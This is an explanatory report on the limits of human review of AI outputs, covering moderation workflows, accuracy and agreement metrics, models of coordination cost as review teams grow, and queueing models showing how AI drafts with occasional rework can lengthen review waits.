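# Coordination costs and the limits of human review of AI outputs

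## What human review teams do and how their work is measured

Human reviewers of AI output judge what an AI system has produced or decided against a standard. They may be called annotators, raters, moderators or code reviewers, but the general term is *reviewer*. Each thing they judge is an *item*, such as a social media post, a model's answer, a reported attack or a change to a program. Companies depend on this work to train AI systems, find their faults before release and catch their mistakes afterwards. Companies can also increase AI output much faster than they can hire people to judge it, so the speed and error rate of review teams, and how both change as teams grow, now matter in practice.

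Human review teams commonly do four kinds of work. Raters compare two answers a language model gave to the same prompt and pick the better one, or score a single answer against a rubric, and developers train the model on those judgments. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) classes this work as annotation, along with older tasks such as scoring essays. Other reviewers check the findings of red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave on purpose. They repeat each reported attack, decide whether it really works and judge how much harm it could do. In offices and software firms, people approve or correct AI drafts, such as contract clauses or pieces of code. On social media, moderators decide on posts that a classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, has flagged as probably breaking the rules. What counts as a correct verdict varies considerably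 between these jobs. Repeating an attack usually shows whether it works, but there may be no correct choice between two polite answers.

The question is urgent now because machines produce so much of the work and make so many of the decisions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations that already use AI agents to process documents, answer customers and write code for live software. These agents are language models that plan, act through software tools and observe the result in a loop. The tasks they can finish alone have grown longer quickly since late 2024, especially in software, so a single approval can cover far more material than before. In content moderation, eight large social media platforms sent the EU's public database 630 million records of moderation actions in the second half of 2025, about 40 a second, according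 to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026). On Facebook, automation made 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary user content in the EU in the first half of 2025, based on figures in Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

### One item's path through a team

Meta publishes enough about its review process for a reader to follow a single post through it, and annotation and code review have much the same stages under other names. At each stage, some working time goes into judgment and some is *coordination cost*, meaning time spent keeping reviewers aligned, through means such as rules, training, routing, second opinions and appeals, rather than making first judgments.

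A post enters the review queue when a user reports it or software flags it. Software then ranks the waiting posts by how severe the possible harm is, how fast people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break a rule (Meta, 2024). This ranking is a form of *triage*, in which reviewers see the riskiest posts first and some posts never reach a person. The share that does is the team's *coverage*. Before Meta ranked posts this way, its reviewers spent most of their time on user reports, many of them about harmless posts. At intake, nobody has judged the post yet, and all the human time has gone into coordination, in the form of writing rules and tuning the ranking.

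Automation then routes the post to the queue of a reviewer with the right language and subject knowledge, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) explains. This is also coordination, and it takes little effort for each post, but someone has to keep track of who is competent in what.

A reviewer looks at a post, decides whether it breaks a rule and marks which one. A nude image may need only a glance. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) gives the example of possible bullying, which takes longer because the answer can depend on how two people know each other. Reviewers also spend time on coordination. At Meta, new reviewers get at least 80 hours of training with a live instructor, then practice on a copy of the review system, and later receive coaching, refresher sessions and policy updates. The initial 80 hours are about 4% of the total for someone who stays a year and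 works 1,800 hours, but about 18% for someone who leaves after three months, so staff turnover alone can raise the share of time spent on coordination.

Review teams sometimes have several reviewers judge the same item and combine their verdicts. This is called *redundancy*, and research teams use it routinely. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), at least two people independently recorded how each of a set of research papers had described its human annotation. They then discussed their differences, and a third person decided any they could not resolve. The team had already held pilot rounds and long discussions for *calibration*, in which reviewers judge the same items and settle their differences so that they all apply one standard. Twelve people spent roughly 500 hours on a final set of 72 annotation tasks, or about seven hours per task. The published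 total does not separate reading time from discussion time.

Second opinions count as coordination, even though the second reviewer is also judging, because the item already has a verdict. They can take nearly as much time as the first judgments. Suppose a team judges 1,000 items at a minute each, and every tenth item goes to a second reviewer, who then discusses it with the first for four minutes. The first judgments take 1,000 minutes. The second opinions add 100 minutes of reading and 800 person-minutes of conversation.

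A reviewer who cannot decide on a post can pass it to a more expert or more senior colleague. This is called *escalation*. At Meta, posts are escalated to subject specialists on the operations or policy teams. If the first reviewer gave no verdict, the specialist's decision is the first judgment, and only the handover counts as coordination.

The person who wrote or reported the post may then appeal. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 2.25 million complaints in the EU about removed user content and restored 786,034 pieces after complaints. Every appeal takes coordination time, and correcting a wrong verdict is *rework*, the later human effort caused by an error that review missed. Users can also take disputes to independent bodies outside the company. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one such body, which received more than 24,000 disputes in the year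 to March 2026 (Davies, 2026).

The last step is an audit. Meta regularly takes random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers and checks them against its policies. Other teams use *seeded errors*, items with a known flaw that a manager slips into the queue to measure how many flaws reviewers catch. Both methods take staff hours that could otherwise be spent clearing the queue.

### Throughput, misses and false alarms

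*Throughput* is the number of items finished per unit of time, by one reviewer or by the whole team. Managers track it alongside *utilisation*, the share of available reviewer time that incoming work takes up, because waiting times rise steeply as that share nears 100%. Neither figure measures accuracy, so a reviewer who approves everything without reading it can have high throughput.

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a bad item that the reviewer approves, and a *false alarm* is an acceptable item that the reviewer rejects. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct, and it does not show how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. If 5% of items are bad, a reviewer who approves everything is 95% accurate but misses every bad item.

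Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell bad from good from their readiness to raise the alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work. Let H be the share of bad items that the reviewer catches and FA the share of acceptable items that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Then

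d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a quicker trigger. Take one reviewer who catches 80% of bad items and rejects 10% of good ones, and another who catches 95% and rejects 32%. Both have a d′ of about 2.1. The second sees no more than the first and simply distrusts more, so a manager who counted only catches would promote the wrong skill. Small tests need care as well, because a reviewer who finds five seeded errors out of five would get an infinite score. The usual repair adds half a catch to the count and one to the number of errors, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

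Reviewers can also miss a problem before they make any decision. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the signs of a problem are accessible, observable and timely from whether the reviewer can notice them. For example, more training does little for a moderator whose screen doesn't show the conversation around a post.

A published error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and that fewer than one in a thousand posts was removed by mistake. Both figures describe the same errors, and neither counts bad posts that stayed up. Appeals reveal only some of those posts. Facebook removed 190,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 after the people who had reported them appealed. According to the European Commission, platforms must also publish the accuracy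 and error rate of their automated moderation. Meta reports the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram. It calls this measure approximate, since some restored posts did break the rules and some wrongly removed posts are never restored. Comparing companies is even harder. The EU introduced a common reporting template in July 2025, but Trujillo and colleagues still found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms they examined.

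### Why agreement can mislead

Measuring accuracy requires a known right answer, and if teams had one for every item, they would not need reviewers. They instead measure *agreement*, which is how often reviewers give the same verdict on the same item. Agreement is simple to compute but easy to misinterpret.

Imagine two reviewers who do not read anything. Each flags 5% of items at random. Over 10,000 items their verdicts will fall, on average, like this:

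| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| A passes | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

They agree on 25 + 9,025 items, or 90.5%. *Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, which is the agreement the pair achieved, so kappa is 0 (perfect agreement would give 1). If 500 of the items were actually bad, each of these reviewers would catch about 25 of them.

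Kunilovskaya and colleagues had annotators record whether research papers stated their own annotators' nation of origin, which papers seldom do. The annotators agreed 88.7% of the time, yet Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is zero when agreement is no better than chance, was −0.05. The researchers attribute the low alpha to the scarcity of positive cases, which makes the estimate unstable, and warn against reading it as real disagreement. The same problem can affect review of AI output, because the dangerous items are often rare, and a few hundred double-checked items may contain too few of them for any agreement figure to mean much.

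Kappa can also be high when reviewers are usually wrong. Suppose a company trains its reviewers to pass any AI answer that cites a source and reject any that does not. Of 1,000 answers, 500 contain a serious error, and 400 of those cite a source. Of the 500 sound answers, 200 cite nothing. The rule therefore gives the right verdict on 400 answers and the wrong one on 600. If two reviewers following the rule each reject 300 answers and disagree on only 20, their agreement is 98%. Agreement expected by chance is 58%, so kappa is 0.95. Yet their accuracy is about 40%, worse than tossing a coin. Adding a third reviewer with the same training would not help, because that reviewer would make the same mistakes.

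The Oversight Board, which hears some final appeals against Meta's decisions, reviewed a case in which two human reviewers had wrongly removed the same post, although Meta's policy on dangerous organisations allows reporting about them. Meta could not explain why, and it did not require its moderators to record their reasons. It also told the Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer a poster's intent and that it removes posts whose intent is unclear, partly to keep enforcement consistent and workable at scale. It is unknown whether that rule caused this error, but a rule like this can make reviewers agree more often while also leading them to remove more posts that the policy allows.

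Low agreement between reviewers is also hard to interpret. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people from annotation teams, trace bad labels to five sources: an annotator who did not follow the instructions, instructions that leave the answer open, an item that lacks the needed information, a question that depends on personal values, and the wrong kind of annotator for the task (such as an AI system standing in for human preferences). Retraining helps with the first but cannot fix an item that lacks information. An easy check is to give the same reviewer the same item again some weeks later, which helps to separate carelessness from a settled difference of opinion. Few papers report doing this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-technology research.

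### Three limits

Arguments about whether human review can keep up tend to run together three shortages that have different causes and different remedies.

One problem a review team can face is a shortage of hours. It can cope only if its hours, at its usual throughput, cover the items that triage sends to people. Companies can fix a shortage directly by spending more on review, but they can also choose to spend less. TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its latest report, a cut of about 41%, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). Its EU audience grew by 9 million over the first half of 2026.

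Expertise is also in short supply. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that overseeing an AI system typically falls either to domain experts, who have the background to judge whether its output is accurate, or to oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. The need for experts depends on the field. Reid and colleagues contrast software, where programs can check much of the output and errors surface quickly, with law, where checking requires a qualified practitioner. Seven of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had struggled with cost and time limits that kept them from using experts regularly. A larger budget helps only slowly, because training a lawyer or a toxicologist takes years. Even a team with plenty of first-line reviewers stalls if every hard item has to wait for the same few specialists.

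The remaining limit is the work of keeping many reviewers to one standard, which can restrict output even when hours and expertise are plentiful. Standards change whenever a company rewrites a rule or retrains its staff. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new workflows, which had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Hiring adds review hours but also coordination work, because each new reviewer needs training and a place in the calibration rounds, and because the number of pairs of reviewers who could come to apply the standard differently grows roughly with the square of the headcount. If coordination time per person rises with team size, a company that doubles its reviewers gets less than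 double the first judgments.

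## Models of how coordination costs grow with team size

As a team grows, the number of pairs of reviewers rises faster than the number of reviewers, but the hours spent on coordination don't necessarily rise as fast as the number of pairs. The increase in hours depends on how often reviewers have to deal with one another, or with the same few people. The four main models of this problem come from software engineering, economics and computing, not from the study of review teams, so each time one is used, someone needs to check that it fits what reviewers do.

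### Pairs who may need to talk

Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, set out to explain why software projects run late. Managers planned in man-months, as though three people working for four months could be swapped for twelve people working for one. Brooks replied that this holds only when workers can divide a task without communicating, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton. In other work, extra people bring two costs. Training grows in line with headcount, because every newcomer has to learn the goals and the plan. Communication can grow faster. If each part of the task must be coordinated separately with every other part, n people form

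n(n − 1) / 2

pairs. Two people make one pair, four make six, and 300 make 44,850.

In Brooks's worked example, three people have four months to do 12 man-months of work. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, leaving nine man-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. Only the other two make progress that month, so the team of five has seven man-months of work left and one month to finish. They also have to divide the work again. Brooks based his law on cases like this, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", and called it an outrageous oversimplification. The delay in the example comes from training and from dividing the work again, not from the number of pairs of workers. Adding people quickly can therefore hurt a team even if its larger size causes no problems.

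The pair count gives the number of possible conversations, not the time they take. Suppose that each colleague a person deals with takes up 1% of that person's week. If everyone deals with everyone, a member of an 11-person team loses 10% of the week and a member of a 51-person team loses half. Total output peaks at about 50 people, who get as much done as 25 people who spent no time coordinating. If people deal only with their manager and their own reports, a team of n has n − 1 links, and the average loss stays below 2% at any team size.

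Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, tested both patterns on AI agents. One agent acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same model, for long software and trading tasks. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight, a 2.5-fold rise. The share would have risen eightfold if every agent had dealt with every other, and about 1.8-fold in a pure reporting tree. The data fitted the tree well but not the fully connected pattern. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise links rising overhead in AI teams to unstructured communication. Nine copies of one model differ greatly from 300 people, but the result shows that workers who share a product need not all talk to each other.

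### Gains from specialising

Some coordination pays for itself. In the Avalon-M1 experiments, teams that barely coordinated scored below average, and so did teams that coordinated heavily. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, an essay first published in 1992, put this trade-off into a formula. They imagine a product that requires many different tasks, all of them essential. A larger team lets each member concentrate on fewer tasks and get better at them. It also creates more chances for people to shirk, mislead one another or fail to fit their work together. Net output per member is

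y = B(n) − C(n)

where B is the benefit of specialising and C is the coordination cost per member. The best team size is the point at which one more specialist would add as much to C as to B.

The best team size can change a lot with coordination costs. If a team of n people produces √n units of output and loses 0.05n to coordination, the best size is 100 people, with a total net output of 5. If the coordination cost per person is halved, the best size becomes 400, with a total net output of 10. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why better routing or clearer rules might change the best team size more than a manager would expect.

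The essay's example of children's doctors applies well to review. Most paediatricians in a city are generalists, because parents often do not know what is wrong and would otherwise have to visit several specialists to find out. Liver disease and cancer have their own specialists because they take so much knowledge to detect and treat. Similarly, splitting reviewers into narrow subjects helps only if someone can tell where an item belongs before anyone has judged it. The model is more useful for an AI-drafted contract for a clinical trial, which may need both a lawyer and a doctor, than for a post that one Spanish-speaking moderator can settle alone.

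### Passing hard items upward

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, starts from the cost of finding the person who knows the answer. Production workers learn to handle common and easy problems and pass the exceptions to specialised problem solvers, as review teams already do when they escalate. Nobody has to learn everything, and a worker who is stuck needs only one link upward.

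There is some evidence that the arrangement works in expert professions. Garicano and Hubbard's *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* fits a model of this kind to the earnings and organisation of US lawyers and estimates that hierarchy raises the industry's production by at least 30%. That figure depends on the model being roughly right. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's wider review, *Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* (2015), reports that early empirical work had confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

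For a review team, the model turns into a staffing ratio. Suppose that each front-line reviewer judges 100 items a day and escalates 5% of them, that an expert needs 30 minutes for each escalated item, and that an expert has six hours a day for this work. One reviewer then creates 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 hours of expert work a day, and

6 / 2.5 = 2.4

so the team needs one expert for every 2.4 reviewers. A team of 240 reviewers would need 100 experts. With only ten experts, the team can finish no more than 2,400 items a day however many front-line reviewers the company hires, because ten experts can settle only 120 escalations. Making the front line faster does not help either, since the expert hours per thousand items stay the same.

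Reducing escalations to 2% would let one expert serve six reviewers. But front-line reviewers would then decide harder items alone, and the resulting misses and false alarms would probably offset some of the saving. The ratio also leaves experts no slack for busy hours, which a shared pool of experts handles better than a single expert assigned to each small group.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) models firms in which AI answers workers' harder questions and human experts oversee its answers. Such a firm can save money by hiring less knowledgeable workers, who then rely on AI for more of their work. The number of workers per expert can drop suddenly when the firm adopts AI, which means it needs more experts for the same number of workers.

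Suppose that cheaper reviewers settle 85 of every 100 items alone, AI guides them through 12 more, and three go straight to an expert. The expert takes five minutes to check each AI-guided item and has to redo one in ten from scratch. The three hard items take 90 minutes and the 12 guided ones take 96, so the expert spends 3.1 hours in total, up from 2.5 before. One expert can now support only 1.9 reviewers. Quicker checks or fewer AI errors could reverse this result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes the number of AI agents that one expert can reliably oversee as an open research question, with the answer likely to vary by goal and field.

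### Waiting and keeping consistent

The last model comes from computing. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, describes how the output of a computer changes as engineers add processors. With N reviewers in place of N processors, his universal scalability law gives the team's output as a multiple of one reviewer's:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

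Here a stands for time lost waiting for something shared, such as an expert or an approval system, and b for time spent keeping everyone consistent. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (Holtman and Gunther, 2008) describes the latter as the delay in making local copies of data or instructions match. A reviewer's memory of the rulebook is a local copy in this sense, and it goes out of date when the rules change.

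If a and b are both zero, output grows in proportion to headcount. If only a is above zero, output levels off at 1/a, a limit that engineers call Amdahl's law. If b is above zero as well, output reaches a peak at

N* = √((1 − a) / b)

and then falls. The table uses a = 0.02 and compares b = 0.00001 with b = 0. The values are purely illustrative.

| Reviewers | Output, b = 0.00001 | Output, b = 0 |
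|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 32.5 | 33.6 |
| 313 | 38.1 | 43.2 |
| 1,000 | 32.3 | 47.7 |

With the small consistency cost, output peaks near 313 reviewers, at about 38 times what one reviewer finishes. A thousand reviewers finish no more than a hundred reviewers do. At the peak, waiting accounts for most of the loss, adding 6.2 to the denominator while consistency adds 1.0. Halving a would barely change the team size at which output peaks, but would raise peak output from 38 to 61 times one reviewer's. A manager of such a team would gain more from shortening the wait for experts than from holding fewer calibration meetings.

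No one is known to have measured a and b for a team of human reviewers. Gunther based his law on performance measurements from many machines, as the software engineer Michael Nygard recounts on the blog Wide Awake Developers (2018). Gunther remarked that the b term resembles Brooks's law if people replace processors, and others have since applied the idea to organisations by analogy. *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* (Colyer, 2015) advises growing companies to involve as few people as possible in each decision. *Work Is Work*, an essay by Coda Hale, counts code reviews among the shared resources that staff wait for.

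Waiting can limit a team's speed even when its members don't need to communicate. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested teams of AI agents that were given their tasks in advance to keep coordination simple. Amdahl's law still set a clear limit on how much faster larger teams finished, because some steps had to wait for others.

AI could also increase the coordination work that each additional colleague creates. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) adds AI to a Brooks-style model in which team members have to integrate each other's AI-boosted output. With assumed values, the team size that finishes a fixed project soonest falls from 100 people without AI to 18 with AI that multiplies each person's output by ten. Most of that fall occurs because AI leaves less human work to share out, which alone would reduce the best size to about 32. The rest depends on whether the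 pieces of work have to fit together, as changes to one program usually do but AI answers to a thousand different users do not.

### The case that separate items escape these costs

Much review work looks more like picking cotton than writing software. Two moderators judging unrelated posts don't need to consult each other, and adding a third doesn't slow them down. Gunther lists read-only queries and parallel text search as work in which both a and b are zero, and checking items against a fixed rulebook is very similar. If the comparison holds, a thousand reviewers can finish a thousand times as much work as one.

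Keeping reviewers to one standard doesn't require comparing every pair either. A manager can test each of 300 reviewers against a single answer key, which takes 300 comparisons instead of 44,850. Or the reviewers can calibrate in groups of ten, and the 30 group leaders can then calibrate with each other, which takes 1,785 comparisons, about 4% of the total for all pairs. Becker and Murphy also note that a firm's rules coordinate the specialists inside it. A written rule lets people act alike without consulting each other, as long as it covers the case at hand.

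The size of real teams also supports the objection. TikTok's latest figure for the EU is 3,738 moderators. With the illustrative values of a and b, that many people would finish only about 17 times as much work as one person, roughly the output of a team of 26. A company is unlikely to overlook waste on that scale, so probably either the true costs are far lower or the moderators work in many teams, divided by language and subject, that rarely interact.

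The objection seems mostly right about throughput on separate items, where the square law is a poor default. The objection is less convincing about consistency, because reviewers can work at full speed while applying different standards, and a formula that counts only finished items does not measure the difference. Experiments at academic conferences have tested whether consistency falls as review organisations grow.

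### What still ties reviewers together

Every reviewer has to learn of each rule change. This alone is a mild burden, since a half-hour weekly briefing takes the same share of each reviewer's time in a team of 20 as in a team of 2,000. But someone must also tell the rule-writers where the rules fail. According to *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019), a summary of the organisation theorist's work, Thompson expected organisations with common rules for many groups to also create liaison posts between those groups and the rule-makers.

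Precedent is a bigger problem. Suppose that each reviewer judges 100 items a day, and that one item in 20,000 exposes a gap in the rules. The policy team fills each gap with a note that every reviewer takes two minutes to read. A team of 200 generates one note a day. A team of 2,000 generates nearly ten, and each reviewer spends almost 20 minutes of a six-hour day reading them. With ten times the staff, total reading time is almost a hundred times as high, even though the reviewers never talk to each other. Output would level off but not fall as the team grew, because fewer verdicts would mean fewer notes, so the burden behaves like Gunther's a and not his b. The burden may grow more slowly than this, since a larger team will often run into gaps that have already been filled.

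The coefficient b would be above zero only if reviewers had to reconcile their verdicts with one another, for example if every verdict bound all reviewers and each new one had to be checked against the rest. Gunther includes in his worst class, where both coefficients are above zero, work on data that many users can change. Review of a shared codebase may be similar, because a change that one reviewer approves can alter what another needs to check.

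Reviewers who share experts depend on one another even if they never meet, as the escalation example shows. Companies can reduce this dependence by training more experts, writing rules that turn hard cases into easy ones, or accepting more front-line errors.

The share of a team's time lost to training and turnover depends more on how fast the team is changing than on its size. If a fifth of a team leaves each year and every replacement gets Meta's 80 hours of instruction, that training takes under 1% of the team's hours, whether it has 300 reviewers or 3,000. That figure excludes trainers' time and newcomers' early mistakes. Brooks's endnotes (O'Reilly's online *Notes and References*) cite Victor Vyssotsky of Bell Laboratories, who estimated that a large project can add about 30% to its staff each year before the strain damages its informal structure. A company that doubles its reviewers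 in a few months to keep pace with AI output would far exceed that rate, though review work may be easier to learn than a large software system.

### Predictions that data could contradict

Each model implies a pattern that staffing records could show to be wrong.

| Model | Expected pattern | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks, if all pairs must talk | Coordination hours per reviewer rise in proportion to headcount | Hours per reviewer stay flat as the team grows |
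| Becker and Murphy | Narrower specialties raise output per person up to some team size, then lower it | Output per person keeps rising, or never rises at all |
| Garicano | Front-line reviewers settle common items, and experts spend their time on exceptions | Experts handle much the same mix of items as the front line |
| Gunther, with a and b above zero | Output levels off, then falls beyond a certain size | Output stays proportional to headcount in very large teams |

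A fair test would hold item difficulty and the error rate constant, because a team can raise its output by reading less carefully. It would also need large teams, because a pilot with 20 people could not show whether output peaks at 300. In the worked example, the consistency cost lowers output by only 3% at 100 reviewers, which ordinary variation between weeks could hide.

Research on open-source software shows how easily such a test can mislead. One group at ETH Zürich studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) reports that this decline was associated with denser networks of people editing one another's code, a sign of coordination overhead. Another group at the same university found the opposite in 104 of its 164 projects, where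 output rose faster than headcount.

In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) reran both analyses. Some of the disagreement came from project selection, since the first group had picked only projects with more than 50 contributors and most of the second group's were smaller. More of it came from measurement. The second group had apparently dropped results that were not strongly significant, which removed the slopes near zero. The first had counted team members over 295 days but output over seven days, and its slopes depended heavily on a project's first few days. Gut and Goldman also cite a later study that sorted projects by size and found slight gains for teams of fewer than 20 contributors and losses for larger ones. Those developers were writing code together, so even that result cannot be assumed to hold for people who judge separate items.

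## Queueing models of review backlogs

A review team can have enough people for its average workload and still build up a long backlog. Items arrive unevenly, some take far longer to judge than others, and reviewers can't save the idle time of a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, estimates the resulting waits and helps explain how AI can save working time but make people wait longer.

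### Why waits rise so steeply

The simplest model has one reviewer. The *arrival rate* λ is the number of items that come in per hour, and the *service time* m is the average time the reviewer needs for one of them. Multiplying them gives the utilisation:

u = λm

A reviewer who receives 48 items an hour and needs a minute for each is therefore busy 80% of the time. If items arrive at random, and most are quick to judge but a few take much longer, the average wait before review begins is

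W = u / (1 − u) × m

| Items per hour, at one minute each | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 48 | 80% | 4 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes |
| 59.4 | 99% | 99 minutes |

Going from 57 to 59.4 items an hour adds about 4% more work and makes the wait five times as long.

Waits rise this fast because a busy reviewer has little spare time to catch up. If the reviewer attends a one-hour calibration meeting, items pile up. Clearing that backlog takes four hours at 80% utilisation and 99 hours at 99%, because new items keep arriving. Coordination can therefore delay a busy team's reviews for much longer than the hours it takes up.

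At 100% utilisation or above, the backlog grows without limit. The team then has to leave some items unreviewed or review each one less thoroughly (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026).

### Why large pools need less slack

Reviewers who share one queue do much better than a lone reviewer, because random highs and lows partly cancel out. Let R be the load, meaning the number of reviewers who would be busy on average if no item had to wait. With random arrivals, the number needed at any moment typically varies by about √R, which is 10% of a load of 100 but only 1% of a load of 10,000. This leads to the square-root staffing rule:

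N ≈ R + β√R

Here N is the number of reviewers, and managers choose a higher β if they want fewer items to wait. Erlang studied this kind of staffing before Halfin and Whitt formalised it in 1981, according to *Heavy-tailed queues in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2017). Its main users have been large call centres, as *Steady-state analysis of a multi-server queue in the Halfin-Whitt regime* (2007) notes.

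With β = 1, the rule gives these figures:

| Load | Spare reviewers | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 200 | 14 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99% |

At 99% utilisation, a lone reviewer's one-minute items wait 99 minutes on average. In an equally busy pool of 10,100 reviewers, about 78% of items don't wait at all and the rest wait less than a second on average.

Few review organisations can work as a single pool, because a reviewer who speaks only Polish, for example, can't judge a post in Tamil. If a load of 10,000 divides evenly among 50 languages or specialties, each pool has a load of 200 and needs about 14 spare reviewers. Together the pools need 50 × √200, or about 707, spare reviewers, while a single pool would need 100. In general, splitting a team into k equal pools multiplies the number of spare reviewers it needs by √k.

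For pools this large, the 607 extra reviewers needed for splitting are a modest addition, about 6% of the workforce. A company could instead forgo hiring them and give each pool only two spare reviewers. About 83% of items would then have to wait, but if each review takes one minute, those items would wait only half a minute on average. Callers might hang up after such a delay, but most review queues could tolerate it. The delay matters more when reviews take longer. If each review takes two hours, the items that have to wait would wait an hour on average.

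Small review pools need the most spare capacity relative to their workload. A pool with enough work to keep four reviewers busy needs six, who are each idle a third of the time on average. Pools for rare languages and scarce expertise are likely to be small, which makes the expert shortage described earlier harder to solve.

Large reviewer pools are more at risk from bad forecasts than from random arrivals. If a company underestimates a load that would occupy 10,000 people by 5%, the extra work would occupy about 500 people, five times the spare capacity that the square-root staffing rule provides. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) considers how to adapt the rule when demand is more volatile than expected.

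Pooling could also slow reviewers down, because they may feel less responsible for a shared queue than for a personal one. The staffing rule does not account for this. A slowdown of about 6% across all reviewers would cancel out the saving from merging the 50 pools.

### When AI drafts come back as rework

The formula for a lone reviewer assumes a particular spread of service times. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula to study tasks in which AI writes a first draft and a person checks it. They argue that AI can lower the average human time per task but make that time less predictable, and that this unpredictability can lengthen the queue.

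Their starting point is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. A newly arrived task first waits for the reviewer to finish the current one, which takes W₀ on average. It then waits for every task ahead of it. On average λW tasks are waiting, and each takes m, so

W = W₀ + λWm = W₀ + uW

W = W₀ / (1 − u)

To find W₀, note that long tasks fill more of the day than short ones, so a new task is more likely to arrive during a long one. On average, half of that task still remains. If S is the time a task takes and E[S²] is the average of its square, then W₀ = λE[S²] / 2, which gives

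W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − u))

Squaring gives long tasks far more weight. The same formula can be written as

W = u / (1 − u) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

where c² is the squared coefficient of variation, the variance of the service time divided by the square of its mean. If every task takes equally long, c² is 0. The simple formula for a lone reviewer is the case where c² is 1.

Bartolucci and Vivo then add imperfect review. After r hours of checking, the chance that an error remains undetected is

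p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p₀ is the chance with no review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review would remove, and κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. Each extra minute of checking catches less than the one before. An error that escapes later costs the same team F hours of rework. The total human time T for an AI draft is therefore r hours in most cases and r + F hours in a few, so

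E[T] = r + pE[F]

E[T²] = r² + 2rpE[F] + pE[F²]

Suppose one person receives a task every two hours on average. Doing a task by hand takes a mean of one hour, with a squared coefficient of variation (c²) of 0.25. Checking an AI draft takes 0.3 hours, but 5% of drafts lead to ten hours of rework.

| | By hand | With AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Average human time per task | 1 hour | 0.3 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.8 hours |
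| Average squared time | 1.25 | 0.09 + 0.3 + 5 = 5.39 |
| Utilisation | 50% | 40% |
| Average wait | 0.5 × 1.25 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.63 hours | 0.5 × 5.39 / (2 × 0.6) = 2.25 hours |

AI saves a fifth of the working time, but the average wait more than triples. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the *variance wedge*. Most drafts need only 18 minutes, but tasks that arrive while the reviewer is fixing an escaped error can wait for hours.

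AI shortens the wait only if

(1 + c²ᴀ) / (1 + c²ʜ) < (mʜ / mᴀ)² × (1 − λmᴀ) / (1 − λmʜ)

where A stands for AI drafts and H for work by hand. The left side measures how much less predictable the work has become. The right side is the amount of unpredictability that the time saved can offset. In the example the left side is 6.7 and the right side is 1.9, so AI fails the test by a wide margin.

The right side grows as the manual queue approaches overload, because saving time then matters more. In the example, AI begins to shorten waits when manual work would keep the person busy about 94% of the time. At that point the average wait is more than ten hours with or without AI. When rework is shorter, AI starts to help at lower utilisation. Bartolucci and Vivo's own illustration has a manual c² of 0.10, half an hour of review per draft and a 15% chance of rework, but the rework is much shorter,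 and AI starts to help at 76% utilisation.

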